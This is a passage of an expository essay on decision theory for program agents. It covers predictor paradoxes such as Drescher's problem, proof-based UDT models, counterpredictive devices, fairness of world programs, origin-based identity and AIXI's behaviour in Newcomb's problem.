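The agent loses because the predictor knows that it will use its computing power. Having that power does no harm in itself, since the agent could leave it unused. Slepnev thought that a person could win here by choosing not to run the simulation, but the formal versions of UDT had no way to stop computing early. An agent that searches every proof up to a large limit can't take advantage of the fact that a shorter search would have been enough, because it will continue to the limit.

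Nesov objected that this predictor amounts to a rock that always forecasts two-boxing, and that nobody can do better against a rock. A later commenter replied that the predictor forecasts by reasoning about how the agent thinks, so it would have made a different forecast about an agent that predictably ignored the simulation.

*Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post by Gram_Stone, borrows a bargaining game from Soares and Fallenstein that has the same feature. Players A and B each name a whole number of dollars from 0 to 10. If the numbers add to 10 or less, each player gets the amount they named. Otherwise both get nothing. B can predict A perfectly, and A knows this, so A can name 9 and expect B to foresee it and settle for 1. Soares and Fallenstein compare A's position to having the first move, and find it unsatisfactory that better prediction can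 harm an agent.

### An agent that trusts the predictor

Drescher's description combines two abilities that a formal model can separate: searching through more proofs and having stronger axioms. ZFC, for example, proves that PA is sound, but PA can't prove that ZFC is sound or even consistent. If one program has the longer search and the other has the stronger axioms, there are two possible models, depending on which program is the agent, and the agent does well in only one of them.

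Both models rely on a lemma about any program B that returns 1 or 2. Suppose ZFC has a short proof that B finishes within N steps, where "short" means roughly as long as the number N written in digits. Then ZFC also has a short proof of this sentence:

```
B() == 1 if and only if PA proves "B() == 1"
```

If PA proves that B returns 1, then B does return 1, because ZFC proves that PA is sound. Conversely, if B returns 1, PA can prove it by following the run one step at a time. That PA proof may be enormous, since it records the state of the program's memory at every step, but the ZFC proof doesn't have to include it, only the general fact that PA can verify any finished run.

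In the model where the agent succeeds, the agent searches ZFC proofs up to a fixed length using the best-to-worst method. It looks for a proof that some action yields $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0. It takes the action in the first such proof it finds, or takes both boxes if it finds none. The predictor searches PA proofs of any length until it finds one that shows what the agent does. It fills the opaque box if the agent takes one box and leaves it empty otherwise.

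1. The agent's search always ends, so the lemma applies to the agent. ZFC quickly proves that the agent returns 1 if and only if PA proves that it does.
2. The predictor fills the box exactly when PA proves that the agent returns 1. So ZFC quickly proves that returning 1 yields 1,000,000 and that returning 2 yields 1,000.
3. If the agent found a proof that some action yields 1,001,000, it would take that action at once. ZFC could verify this run and would prove that the payoff is 1,001,000, contradicting step 2. So if ZFC is consistent, the agent finds no such proof.
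4. The same argument rules out a proof that returning 2 yields 1,000,000. The agent does find the proof that returning 1 yields 1,000,000, so it returns 1.
5. PA can verify the agent's run. The predictor therefore finds a proof that the agent takes one box, and fills the opaque box.

The agent gets $1,000,000 if its search limit is high enough for it to find the proofs in step 2. It can prove that the forecast will match its action, but it doesn't search far enough to find out what the forecast is.

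### An agent that computes the forecast

In the other model, which closely resembles the one Slepnev published in 2011, the two programs swap methods. The predictor searches ZFC proofs up to a fixed length. If it finds no proof about the agent's action, it leaves the opaque box empty. The agent searches PA proofs of any length, again from the best payoff to the worst. It uses a halting oracle to detect when no proof exists.

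1. The predictor's search always ends, so the lemma applies to the predictor. ZFC quickly proves that the predictor fills the box if and only if PA proves that it does.
2. Suppose the box is full. Then PA proves that it is full, and therefore that returning 2 yields 1,001,000. This is the payoff the agent looks for first, and only action 2 can yield it, so the agent returns 2.
3. Suppose the box is empty. Then PA proves that returning 1 yields 0 and returning 2 yields 1,000. If PA also linked an action to a higher payoff, the agent would take such an action and PA would have proved a falsehood. PA is sound, so the agent returns 2.
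4. The agent therefore returns 2 whatever the box contains. ZFC can carry out this argument in a short proof, which the predictor finds, so it leaves the box empty.

The agent gets $1,000. The two models have the same payoffs, and the predictor is right in both, but they differ in whether the agent or the predictor has the stronger axioms. The successful agent's axioms are strong enough to prove that the predictor reasons correctly, so when it proves something about its own action, it also learns what the predictor will conclude. The unsuccessful agent can't prove that its predictor reasons correctly, but it can follow every step of the predictor's reasoning and so prove what is in the box independently of its own action. Its predictor has the stronger axioms and uses them to foresee how the agent will respond to each forecast.

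With proof limits, one has to check that every argument fits within them. A version based on an idea of the researcher Jessica Taylor avoids this by replacing the long search with a more powerful oracle. It uses a formal system called PA+Π₁, which consists of PA and every true sentence of the form "for every number n, n has property F", where F can be checked for any particular n by a finite calculation. "PA is consistent" is such a sentence, because it means that no number encodes a proof of a contradiction in PA. With these axioms, proofs can in effect use the answers of a halting oracle. Determining what PA+Π₁ proves requires an oracle one level higher.

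The lemma extends to any sentence built from sentences of this form with "and", "or" and "not". ZFC proves that such a sentence is true if and only if PA+Π₁ proves it. ZFC proves that PA+Π₁ is sound, so the sentence is true if PA+Π₁ proves it. Conversely, if the sentence is true, PA+Π₁ can prove it by proving or refuting each of its parts. Each true part of the form "for every n" is an axiom, and each false one has a counterexample that PA can check.

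The results are the same as before. An agent that uses ZFC and an ordinary halting oracle takes one box when the predictor uses PA+Π₁ and the higher oracle. If the two programs exchange systems and oracles, the agent takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty. The results don't depend on oracles, because they also hold in a finite version where both programs have proof limits, one much larger than the other.

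### Is the losing agent making a mistake?

One could argue that the agent in the losing model is right to take both boxes. The agent reasons in PA, which can't prove that ZFC is consistent. As far as the agent can tell, the predictor might rely on a system that proves falsehoods, so it can't be sure that the prediction will match its action. Newcomb's problem is only puzzling for someone who has reason to think the predictor is reliable.

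This reply has some force, but it doesn't fit what the agent proves. If the agent merely lacked information about the predictor, we might expect it to prove nothing about what one-boxing would yield. Instead, PA proves that one-boxing yields $0, as a two-boxer would conclude, and doesn't prove that it yields $1,000,000.

Trusting the predictor wouldn't help either. Suppose we give the agent a stronger sound proof system, one that proves ZFC is sound, and still let it search without limit. If the predictor filled the box, the agent could prove this by following the predictor's run, and would then take both boxes. But the predictor fills the box only when it has found a ZFC proof that the agent takes one box, so ZFC would have proved a falsehood. Since ZFC is sound, the box must be empty. The agent loses the million because it can prove what the forecast is separately from its own choice.

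### Keeping the forecast unpredictable

Nesov proposed solving the problem with the diagonal rule, which agents otherwise use to avoid proving what they will do. Here the agent applies the rule to the predictor's forecast. If the agent proves within its first M steps of reasoning that the predictor forecasts one-boxing, it takes both boxes.

The proposal needs a predictor that tries to prove that the agent takes one box and forecasts two-boxing if it fails. A forecast of one-boxing is then always correct if the predictor's system is sound. So the agent can't prove within M steps that the forecast is one-boxing, because the rule would then have it take both boxes, making the forecast wrong. It may still be able to prove a conditional, such as "if I take one box, the predictor forecasts one-boxing", which is enough for it to choose.

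Another contributor asked how this could work, and reported that Slepnev didn't understand it either. If the predictor forecasts one-boxing, an agent that examines enough proofs will eventually find one that traces the predictor's run. Nesov answered that the agent finds the conditional early, acts on it and stops before reaching that proof. This may also make the agent simple enough for the weak predictor to follow. M is tiny compared with the number of steps the agent could take.

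Nesov suggested that this might work but didn't prove it. The agent has to find the conditional before it can trace the predictor, and the predictor has to find a matching argument with even fewer resources. The proposal doesn't ensure that proofs of the right lengths exist.

### Deciding early

Nesov's proposal relies largely on stopping in time. A reader of Slepnev's post suggested building this in directly by letting proofs mention their own length. Both programs could then prove that any decision based on a very long proof leads to an empty box, and the agent would choose a shorter proof. But the existing algorithms had no rule for responding to such a discovery, so they would find the long proof anyway and act on it.

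In the limited predictor problem, the predictor runs the agent for N steps and predicts two-boxing if the agent hasn't finished by then. An agent with a halting oracle can solve this problem when N is large enough, because the oracle answers instantly and the agent can prove it will finish in time.

Without an oracle, the agent must track its own running time. It can search for proofs of sentences such as "if I return 1 within T steps, the payoff is 1,000,000", then act within the time limit to make the premise true. It therefore chooses how long to think as well as what to do. This extends quining, since a program that has its own code can also calculate how long it has been running.

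The method fails when N is large and has no short definition. The predictor's code then has to contain N in full, so it is at least as long as N written in binary. A proof about the world program has to quote that code, so it is even longer. There are more than N strings of that length, and an agent that tries them one by one will run out of time before it reaches the proof. The method works only when N is huge but has a short definition. In one version, the agent's running time is doubly exponential in the length of the proof it needs, so the predictor's code would have to define N with something like three stacked exponentials.

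An early decision is also awkward if the agent must report the simulation's result as well as choose between the boxes. The designer of one algorithm for Drescher's problem suggested that the agent could split its output, choosing between the boxes quickly and filling in the report later. The agent might then have to prove that its later self will complete the report correctly, which raises the familiar difficulties of a program reasoning about its own reliability.

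### Choosing a policy before computing

In counterfactual mugging, a UDT agent chooses its policy using the beliefs it had before it saw the coin. One can treat the result of a long calculation as another kind of observation, and have the agent choose a policy before it finishes calculating. Demski (2017) develops this idea in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*.

The proposal uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove or refute them. It works like a betting market in which programs trade on the statements and the prices serve as probabilities. The prices become more sensible the longer the market runs. Demski's agent runs the market briefly and uses those early prices to choose a policy, which is a program that specifies how to act on the prices after a much longer run.

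In Drescher's problem, the short run has to be short enough for the weak predictor to reproduce. At that stage the agent doesn't know the forecast, but it can expect a policy of one-boxing to go with a full box, so it chooses that policy. The predictor works out which policy the agent has chosen and fills the box. The agent can later calculate exactly what the predictor did, but it still follows the policy and takes one box.

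The best policy depends on the details of the predictor. If the predictor fills the box whenever it is at least 95% confident that the agent will one-box, the agent's best policy is to one-box with probability just above 0.95. This earns the agent about $1,000,050 on average, since it gets the extra $1,000 in nearly 5% of cases. If the predictor instead puts in an amount proportional to its confidence, each percentage point of doubt costs the agent $10,000 and gains it only $10, so the agent should always one-box.

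Demski calls the method a "dirty trick" because its success depends on when the agent chooses its policy. If the agent chooses too early, the market's prices are still chaotic. If it chooses too late, it already knows the forecast and faces Drescher's original problem again. Demski has no general rule for choosing the moment, and an agent that chooses earlier also takes longer to find good policies.

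In some problems, there may be no suitable moment for the agent to choose its policy. Demski imagines a creator who runs an agent only after checking that it will plant flowers. Planting is bad for the agent, but not as bad as never existing. An agent that chooses its policy before it knows whether it exists will decide to plant. But if its initial axioms or sense data already imply that it exists, it has no earlier stage at which to choose. The method also fails on the troll bridge problem, because the early stage eventually includes the proof that crossing is bad, however slowly that stage grows.

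The proposal still helps explain what goes wrong in these problems. A programmer can compare different agents in the same world program, but the agent inside it can't. Demski suggests that an agent can mostly recover the programmer's view by going back to a stage when it knew less. On this account, there is no single correct way to divide the problem into a choice and its consequences, and the division changes with the amount of computing.

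### Agents that defy the forecast

Drescher's agent is easy to predict, and that is its trouble. A small change to the code produces an agent like the one in Keller's proof, which no predictor of this kind can get right:

```
def contrary_agent():
    if predictor() == 1:
        return 2
    return 1
```

If the predictor runs this agent, the two programs call each other forever. A predictor that stops after N steps and predicts two-boxing does finish, but the agent then takes one box, so the prediction is wrong.

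A predictor that searches a limited number of PA proofs about the agent does no better. If it proved that the agent takes one box, it would forecast one-boxing, and the agent would take both. If it proved that the agent takes both, the agent would take one. PA is sound, so the predictor finds neither proof and falls back on a default. Nesov points out that, in general, a sound predictor can't reach any conclusion about an agent that follows the diagonal rule. If the default is two-boxing, the opaque box is empty and the agent takes only that box, so it gets $0, the worst payoff in the problem.

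Philosophers have discussed machines like this since the 1960s. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a red light and a green light. If someone feeds it the prediction that it will flash green, it flashes red, and vice versa. Such a machine is easy to build and entirely deterministic. In 1814, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that could calculate the whole future of a deterministic universe from its laws and the position and motion of every particle. If that intelligence has to reveal its prediction to the box, the prediction apparently must be right but also can't be, because the box does the opposite of whatever is predicted.

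Michael Scriven introduced the puzzle in 1965, in a version where nobody reveals the prediction. His device has the same information as the predictor, repeats its calculation, and does the opposite of the result. The outcome may then depend on which of them calculates faster, a question that also matters in Drescher's problem. In Ismael's version, speed doesn't matter because the predictor has to state its prediction before the device acts.

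### Does this tell us anything about determinism?

Ismael's answer has two parts, one of which concerns physics. In a Newtonian universe, no list of past events settles what happens next, because the laws always allow for an unlisted object that could change the result. The list settles the future only together with the claim that it is complete, and no observer inside the universe can gather the information needed to establish that. The point is clearer in special relativity, where nothing travels faster than light, so what happens here tomorrow may depend on distant events that couldn't have affected anything here today. The state of the whole universe can therefore determine the future even though no part of the universe has access to enough of that state to make a perfect prediction.

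The device's behaviour depends on what the predictor announces, so the predictor has to work out its own announcement first. Each announcement it considers changes the behaviour it is trying to predict, so it never reaches a stable answer. But someone else who sees which prediction goes into the device can immediately tell which light will flash.

Only this second point applies to a world program, which has no distant events or outside inputs. The predictor can get the program's complete text through quining, yet contrary_agent() still defeats the predictor, so missing information can't be the general explanation.

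Syrakos (2024), in *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability*, argues that the puzzle has no bearing on determinism. One of his examples starts with the equation x − 1 = 0, whose solution is x = 1. Suppose you have to report your answer, p, by adding it to the right-hand side, so that the equation becomes x − 1 = p. Your report is correct only if p = x, which would mean −1 = 0. You could solve the original equation, but the rule for reporting the answer replaces it with a problem that has no solution.

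Syrakos makes the same point with a row of dominoes and a heavy block that fits into either of two slots just beyond the last domino. In the nearer slot, the block props the last domino up. In the farther slot, it leaves room for the domino to fall. Anyone who knows where the block is can predict what happens. But the rules require the predictor to put the block in the nearer slot to forecast a fall, and in the farther slot to forecast that the domino will stand. A correct forecast would therefore require the last domino to fall while the block holds it up, or to stand with nothing holding it up. The laws forbid both, which shows how strictly they fix the outcome.

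A predictor that is itself part of the deterministic system faces the same inconsistency, Syrakos argues. It also faces a separate obstacle, because no physical system can predict its own complete future state, even if nothing is trying to defy it. (This limit doesn't prevent a program from proving something about its own output, as the program that uses Löb's theorem to prove that it returns 1 does before returning it.)

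Some philosophers have hoped that the paradox leaves room for free will in a deterministic world. Syrakos would like people to have a freedom that physics doesn't determine, but thinks the paradox supports neither that view nor the attempt to reconcile free will with determinism. This seems right for programs, at least, because contrary_agent() is as deterministic as any other program, and its output follows from the predictor's output in one step. Ismael's distinction between a determined universe and a predictor with enough information is still worth making, but it rests on facts about space and time that would hold even if nobody had built a contrary machine.

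### Forecasts that the agent sees

When an agent learns the forecast before choosing, whether a correct forecast exists depends on how the agent would respond to each possible forecast. A deterministic agent with two actions can respond to the two forecasts in four ways.

| Agent's response to the forecast | Correct forecasts | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box regardless | One box | $1,000,000 |
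| Takes both boxes regardless | Two boxes | $1,000 |
| Does what the predictor forecast | Either | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
| Does the opposite | None | $1,001,000 or $0 |

The first three rows give the payoffs when the predictor forecasts correctly. In the third row, any forecast would be correct, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the predictor makes. Ismael treats such self-fulfilling predictions as the more welcome side of the same effect. If announcing something will make it true, a person can choose what to announce without worrying about the evidence.

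If the forecast stays hidden, contrary_agent() can't carry out its plan because it doesn't know what to defy. A predictor can then forecast whatever it does instead. The usual version of Newcomb's problem hides the forecast in a closed box, so it doesn't turn into Ismael's puzzle.

Drescher's agent can calculate the forecast, so the closed box might as well be transparent to it. Whatever the agent learns about the contents, it finds that taking both boxes pays $1,000 more, which puts it in the second row of the table. The only correct forecast is therefore that it will take both boxes. Demski's agent learns just as much from the same calculation, but it has already chosen the policy in the first row.

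## Which world programs are fair tests of a decision theory

Drescher's agent misses a million dollars because of the way it reasons, although the predictor forecasts its choice correctly. As Slepnev acknowledged, the author of a world program can also rig it much more openly, by having it read the agent's code:

```
def biased():
    opaque = 0 if source(agent) == Q else 1000000
    clear = 1000 if agent() == 2 else 0
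    return opaque + clear
```

Here source(agent) is the player's text, and Q is the text of one particular agent. The player's choice has no effect on the opaque box, so any sensible agent takes both boxes. The agent whose text is Q gets $1,000, and all the others get $1,001,000. Yudkowsky describes a predictor like this in answer to causal theorists who think Newcomb's predictor punishes rational people. A commenter on *Identity and quining in UDT* (Kosoy, 2015) imagined a blunter world, in which if a computer starts running a certain algorithm, a proton beam destroys it before it can act. One can write such a world for any algorithm, so we can't judge how well an algorithm chooses from its loss there.

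### Decision-determined problems

Yudkowsky counts a problem as fair if it is decision-determined, meaning that the rules for turning the agent's behaviour into a payoff refer to nothing about the agent except what it decides, at any point in the problem's past or future. The rules can involve chance, but they can't refer to the agent's code, name or age. A world program passes this test if it calls agent() and uses only the number agent() returns, so the four-line world() passes and biased() fails. Nozick's original problem also fails, because it has a special rule for agents who choose at random.

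As Yudkowsky states it, the definition covers only decisions the agent actually faces. It excludes counterfactual mugging, because the payoff after tails depends on a decision the agent never has to make. A natural extension lets the payoff depend on the agent's whole policy.

Past results can't establish that a problem is decision-determined. Suppose that everyone who chose vaccine A was ill for a week, and the few who chose vaccine B were ill for a month. People who made the same choice had the same outcome. But everyone who chose B had a gene that made them react badly to it, and B would have made people without the gene ill for only a day. The outcome depends on the gene as well as the choice, so the problem isn't decision-determined, and anyone who knows they lack the gene would be foolish to choose A.

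Causal theorists could ask for a narrower class of problems, in which the payoff depends only on acts the agent has already carried out. Yudkowsky calls these action-determined, and no agent can outperform a CDT agent on them. Newcomb's problem isn't action-determined, because its payoff depends on a forecast made before the act. But the narrower class also excludes many everyday situations, because people constantly predict each other. In an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a driver finds a stranger stranded in the desert who promises a reward on reaching home. Yudkowsky supposes that the rescue would cost the driver $20 and that the reward is $100. A selfish stranger would gain nothing by paying once home, and a driver who is a good judge of character will foresee this and drive on. The driver does so to protect their own money, not to reward irrationality.

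For decision-determined problems, Yudkowsky imagines an ideal agent called Gloria, which knows the payoff of each choice and picks the choice with the highest payoff. Agents who make the same choice in these problems face the same prospects, so none can systematically do better than Gloria. It is less clear that any actual algorithm can choose as Gloria does in every such problem.

### The anti-Newcomb problem

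In *Problematic Problems for TDT*, drnickbone (2012) described a problem that passes this test and still seems to pick on one theory. The original target was timeless decision theory (TDT), the theory in Yudkowsky's 2010 paper, which also one-boxes in Newcomb's problem. Kosoy later posed it for UDT and named it the anti-Newcomb problem:

```
def anti_newcomb():
    opaque = 0 if udt_agent() == 2 else 1000000
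    clear = 1000 if agent() == 2 else 0
    return opaque + clear
```

The function udt_agent() is a fixed UDT agent that chooses as though it were the player. The predictor runs it whoever is actually playing.

If the player is that same UDT agent, it faces the ordinary Newcomb's problem and takes one box for $1,000,000. The fixed copy reasons the same way and also returns 1, so the opaque box is always full. Every other program gets $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,001,000 for taking both. A CDT agent takes both and gets $1,000 more than the UDT agent. drnickbone points out that the clear box could hold almost a million, in which case the CDT agent would get nearly twice as much as the UDT agent.

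The two lines that fill the boxes match those of world2(), but there the predictor was a separate program guaranteed to return the same number as the player, and here there is no such guarantee. The predictor is right about one-boxers and wrong about everyone who takes both boxes. The program still satisfies Yudkowsky's definition, which requires only that it use nothing about the player except the number the player returns, though one could say that the predictor isn't predicting the player at all.

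Kosoy concludes that UDT isn't reflectively consistent, meaning that a UDT agent about to face this problem would rewrite itself if it could. This is true if the player alone can rewrite itself. If the fixed copy can too, and does so in the same way, both take two boxes and the player leaves with $1,000.

### Finding oneself by matching code

The UDT agent loses the extra $1,000 because it treats its decision as settling the output of every program it can prove equivalent to its own source code, which it has by quining. In anti_newcomb() it finds two such programs, one of which is there only because the predictor's designer included it. Kosoy finds this an odd way for a machine to identify itself. Someone who builds a robot knows where its program is running, and has no obvious reason to make the robot treat another program as itself just because it has the same code.

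A trivial difference in code might be enough for an agent to escape the problem. In the discussion of drnickbone's post, a reader imagined two agents, Alice and Bob, whose programs differ only in a comment giving the agent's name. The predictor runs Alice's code and reveals it. Alice can't tell herself apart from the simulation, so she takes one box. Bob sees that the name in the code isn't his, concludes that Alice will take one box whatever he does, and takes both.

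drnickbone worried that agents who separate themselves this easily would also stop cooperating with each other in the prisoner's dilemma, like the programs that compare texts. The reader thought they needn't. In the prisoner's dilemma, Bob examines Alice while Alice examines Bob, so each faces an opponent that is identical except for the name, and the same reasoning leads both to cooperate. In the anti-Newcomb problem, Bob examines an Alice who is examining Alice, and the symmetry is gone.

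Even so, small changes to the problem can block Bob's escape. If the predictor reveals only that the simulated agent follows TDT, and not its full text, Bob can't rule out being the agent it simulated. Another predictor can always run Bob's code instead.

### Identity by origin

Kosoy's proposal is that an agent should identify itself by where it came from. Suppose that a builder, which may be a programmer or an earlier version of the agent, writes the agent's program. The agent then asks what it would be best for the builder to have written. For a game without observations, the two approaches choose the action a that makes one of these averages largest:

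```
by source code:  E( world() | agent() returns a )
by origin:       E( world() | builder() writes a program that returns a )
```

The averages reflect the agent's uncertainty about what the various programs return. The first line is inside agent() and refers to agent(), so it needs quining. The second refers only to the builder, so even agents that can't read their own code, which seem to include humans, could use it.

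In Newcomb's problem, the predictor runs whatever program the builder wrote, so the origin-based agent takes one box. In anti_newcomb(), the builder's work doesn't affect udt_agent(), so the origin-based agent takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000.

The formula isn't yet reliable, because an agent with enough computing power may suspect that its builder wrote a program that uses the same formula. If the agent supposes that this program returns 1, it gains evidence about what other programs using the formula return, including one that a predictor might run. In some cases the agent would again take one box where Kosoy thinks it should take both. To fix this, Kosoy has the agent imagine that the builder wrote a lookup table, which lists an answer for every possible input. A table doesn't reason, so its contents carry no such evidence. The table would be astronomically large for an agent with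 many possible inputs, so Kosoy replaces it with ordinary programs under a time limit. A version that considers only the input actually received needs less computation, but it fails on problems like counterfactual mugging, and Kosoy's fix for that reintroduces quining.

Quining may also be needed earlier, when the agent is built. An origin-based agent has to contain a description of its builder, and a builder that is itself a program would presumably get that description by quining. Kosoy accepts that a human programmer can't write a formal model of herself into a machine, and suggests using a generic builder, averaged over all physical theories that contain the agent's hardware. Dai objected in the comments that an agent with more computing power than its builder can simulate the builder and find out what it wrote, and must then suppose things it knows to be false. Kosoy's tentative answer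 was to calculate the averages using only as much computing power as the builder had, which resembles Demski's method of choosing a policy early.

The proposal also changes how agents treat their copies. If two builders are in symmetrical positions, supposing that one writes a cooperator implies that the other does too, so their agents cooperate. An agent also cooperates with a copy made after its builder has finished. But if an identical program exists by coincidence, nothing the builder writes affects it, so an origin-based agent and its accidental twin both defect. With the earlier twin payoffs, each gets 1, whereas two ordinary UDT agents would each get 2. Kosoy regards this as correct, because a builder who knew that the accidental twin would cooperate could do better by building a defector.

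### A predictor aimed at the new theory

The same kind of predictor can target origin-based agents by running a fixed origin-based agent. The table shows the payoffs when the predictor runs different programs.

| Predictor runs | UDT player | Origin-based player | Player that always takes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player's own program | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| A fixed UDT agent | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,001,000 |
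| A fixed origin-based agent | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

In the last row, the builder can't influence the fixed agent, so the best program takes both boxes. The fixed agent reasons the same way, and the opaque box is empty. Kosoy accepts this result. No player gets more than $1,000, so no other design would have done better.

A commenter objected that if origin-based agents took one box, the fixed agent would too, and the player would have $1,000,000. Kosoy's claim that one-boxing pays nothing here depends on assuming that the fixed agent takes both boxes, which is what the theory is supposed to decide. Kosoy replied that the correct algorithm is the one a rational builder would install, and that installing a different one wouldn't fill the box.

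The objection seems stronger than Kosoy allows, since the builder treats the fixed agent as a CDT agent treats a box that someone has already filled. Yet Yudkowsky's ideal agent, Gloria, does no better than a CDT agent when the predictor runs Gloria. If Gloria took one box, the opaque box would be full and taking both would pay more, so an agent that always makes the best-paid choice would not have taken one. Gloria therefore takes both boxes and gets $1,000. No other player gets more in that world, whereas a UDT agent in its own anti-Newcomb problem gets a million dollars, $1,000 less than the others.

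Another complaint is that the problem is a Newcomb problem for only one algorithm. The contents of the opaque box depend on the UDT player's decision but are fixed for every other player. A reader of drnickbone's post described this as a difference in information, since every other player knows that it isn't the agent in the simulation, while a TDT player lacks this knowledge because of the algorithm it runs, whatever it decides. On this view, the problem is unfair in a way that Yudkowsky's definition doesn't capture.

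A tighter definition could exclude any world program that contains a copy of a particular theory, but no general method recognises every disguised copy. That definition would also exclude ordinary encounters, such as a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent who happens to follow UDT.

### Diagonal problems and private randomness

In the anti-Newcomb problem, the targeted agent still does well. A harsher program leaves it with nothing:

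```
def diagonal():
    return 0 if agent() == fixed_agent() else 1000
```

If the player is the same deterministic algorithm as fixed_agent(), the two always return the same number and the player gets 0. A program that returns the other number gets 1,000. The payoff again depends only on what the player returns.

Kosoy's defence is to let agents use random numbers that the rest of the world can't see. If the fixed agent tosses a fair coin, the player matches it half the time whatever the player does. Every algorithm then averages $500, so none does better than the targeted one.

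Simple randomising does not solve the second problem in drnickbone's post. The player may take one of ten boxes. The predictor runs a TDT agent many times, finds the box the agent is least likely to take, and puts $1 million there. If several boxes tie, the predictor uses the lowest-numbered one. The smallest of ten probabilities that add up to 1 is at most 1/10, so a TDT player has at most a 10% chance of winning. It reaches 10% by choosing all ten boxes equally often. The predictor then breaks the tie by putting the money in box 1, and any other agent that works this out can take it with certainty.

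In reply to a similar objection, Kosoy considered a predictor that compares how often the player and a fixed agent make each choice, and penalises the player if the frequencies are close. The suggested defence is a random password, which the builder gives the agent before anyone copies it. All copies of the player share the password, but the predictor can't read it and the fixed agent has a different one. The player can use the password to choose frequencies that the fixed agent is unlikely to match. A commenter complained that this defeats the purpose of having a predictor. Kosoy pointed out that Newcomb's problem still works, because its predictor runs a copy of the player with the same password.

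The password can also help with the ten boxes if all the simulated runs share one. Suppose the algorithm uses its password to choose box 1 or box 2 with equal probability, and then always takes that box. If the simulated agent chooses box 1, the other nine tie at zero and the money goes in box 2. If it chooses box 2, the money goes in box 1. A player with its own password wins half the time, and nobody who lacks the simulated agent's password can do better. But if the predictor gives every run a new password, the 10% limit applies again.

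### What a win or a loss can show

A simple check on any result is to change which algorithm the world program names and see whether the loser changes too. In biased(), the loser is whichever agent has the text Q. Newcomb's problem names no algorithm, so a loss there results from the agent's choice, though causal theorists deny that the loss makes the choice irrational. A win also shows little about the agent's reasoning, because a program that always returns 1 gets the million too.

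The problem remains even when a world program names several theories and treats them evenly. A reader of drnickbone's post describes a variant in which the predictor tosses a coin to decide whether to run a CDT agent or a TDT agent. The CDT agent takes both boxes and the TDT agent takes one, so the opaque box is full half the time. TDT players average $500,000 and CDT players $501,000. But if CDT agents also took one box, the opaque box would always be full and they would average $1,000,000, which is $499,000 more than they get by taking both.

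Some losses come from missing knowledge rather than a bad way of choosing. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves this for a version of UDT written in provability logic, on problems that are provably fair, meaning that two agents who act alike provably get the same outcome. On any such problem, UDT does at least as well as a given rival if its formal system can prove what the rival does and gets. In anti_newcomb(), for instance, giving a UDT player the extra axiom that udt_agent() returns 1 would let it prove that taking both boxes yields 1,001,000, and it would take them. But the modified player would be a different program from the one the predictor runs, and someone could write a new anti-Newcomb problem around it.

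The condition of provable fairness can exclude worlds where the predictor searches for proofs, because such a predictor may not treat all one-boxers alike, as one that runs the agent does. For example, an agent with a halting oracle might return 1 if PA is consistent and 2 otherwise. It returns 1, but PA can't prove this. If the predictor fills the opaque box only when PA proves that the agent takes one box, this agent gets nothing, while a program that simply returns 1 gets $1,000,000. An agent may lose in such a world only because it is hard to predict. The limited predictor problem is unfair in the same sense, because a slow one-boxer finds the box empty.

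How much a fair loss matters also depends on how likely agents are to meet the problem. drnickbone asked whether Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma might simply be more common than problems aimed at one theory, and Kosoy admitted having had no realistic case in mind. Dai offered one. Suppose that most advanced agents in the universe follow UDT and cooperate with each other, and that humans, who don't yet follow it, are about to build a machine that will meet an alien one. Each machine must decide whether to arm, with payoffs like those of the prisoner's dilemma. If the alien machine will cooperate whatever the humans build, the humans gain by building one that defects. For an origin-based machine, the choice depends on how closely its designers' reasoning matches that of the other machine's alien designers.

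## Agents that learn about their predictor instead of reading its code

Nearly every agent so far has had the full text of the world program, through quining or as an argument. An agent without that text has to learn from experience how the predictor's forecasts relate to its choices. Whether it ends up taking one box depends on which relations it can represent and on what the predictor sees.

### A learner outside its environment

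In the standard theory of reinforcement learning, an agent takes an action, receives an observation and a reward, and repeats. AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is an idealised agent of this kind. It considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and discards those that conflict with its observations. It then chooses the actions with the highest average reward across the rest. No program can carry out this calculation exactly, so AIXI is more powerful than any environment it considers.

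Each of these environments is a program that takes the agent's actions as input, so it has the same form as world3(action). In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call AIXI a Cartesian dualist because it assumes that nothing in the environment can alter its policy.

LessWrong contributors have argued over what AIXI would do in Newcomb's problem. Suppose it plays once, after long experience of ordinary physics. In some of the remaining programs the opaque box is already full, in some it is already empty, and in others its contents depend on the action input. AIXI runs each program with each action. If the contents are already fixed, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. If they depend on the input, taking one box pays $999,000 more. Let w be the total weight of the programs in which they depend on the input. AIXI takes one box if

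```
999,000 × w > 1,000 × (1 − w)
```

which holds when w is greater than 1/1000. Those who expect AIXI to take both boxes think w is smaller than this, because such programs let an action settle the contents of a box that somebody filled earlier. A predictor could follow this argument without computing AIXI's formula, and would leave the box empty.

Their opponents reply that a program can leave the contents undecided until it receives the action, and that no observation of a closed box rules this out. They add that if AIXI is convinced the forecasts are reliable, programs that make the contents depend on the action must already have most of the weight. Neither side has a proof.

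The reply seems stronger if AIXI has played before and sometimes took one box and sometimes both. A program in which the box's contents depend on AIXI's action then explains the record simply, whereas a program that fills the box in advance has to predict or list AIXI's past choices. But if AIXI has always taken both boxes, a program in which the box is always empty explains the record just as well.

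In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) trace the difficulty to the standard setup, which needs a probability distribution over outcomes for each action. EDT and CDT supply different distributions for Newcomb's problem, so whoever writes down the environment has already chosen between the two theories.

### Learning the value of each action

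Practical learners don't consider every computable environment. Many are value-based, meaning they keep a running estimate of how much reward each action brings and usually take the action with the highest estimate. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues worked out what such learners do when the environment responds to their policy.

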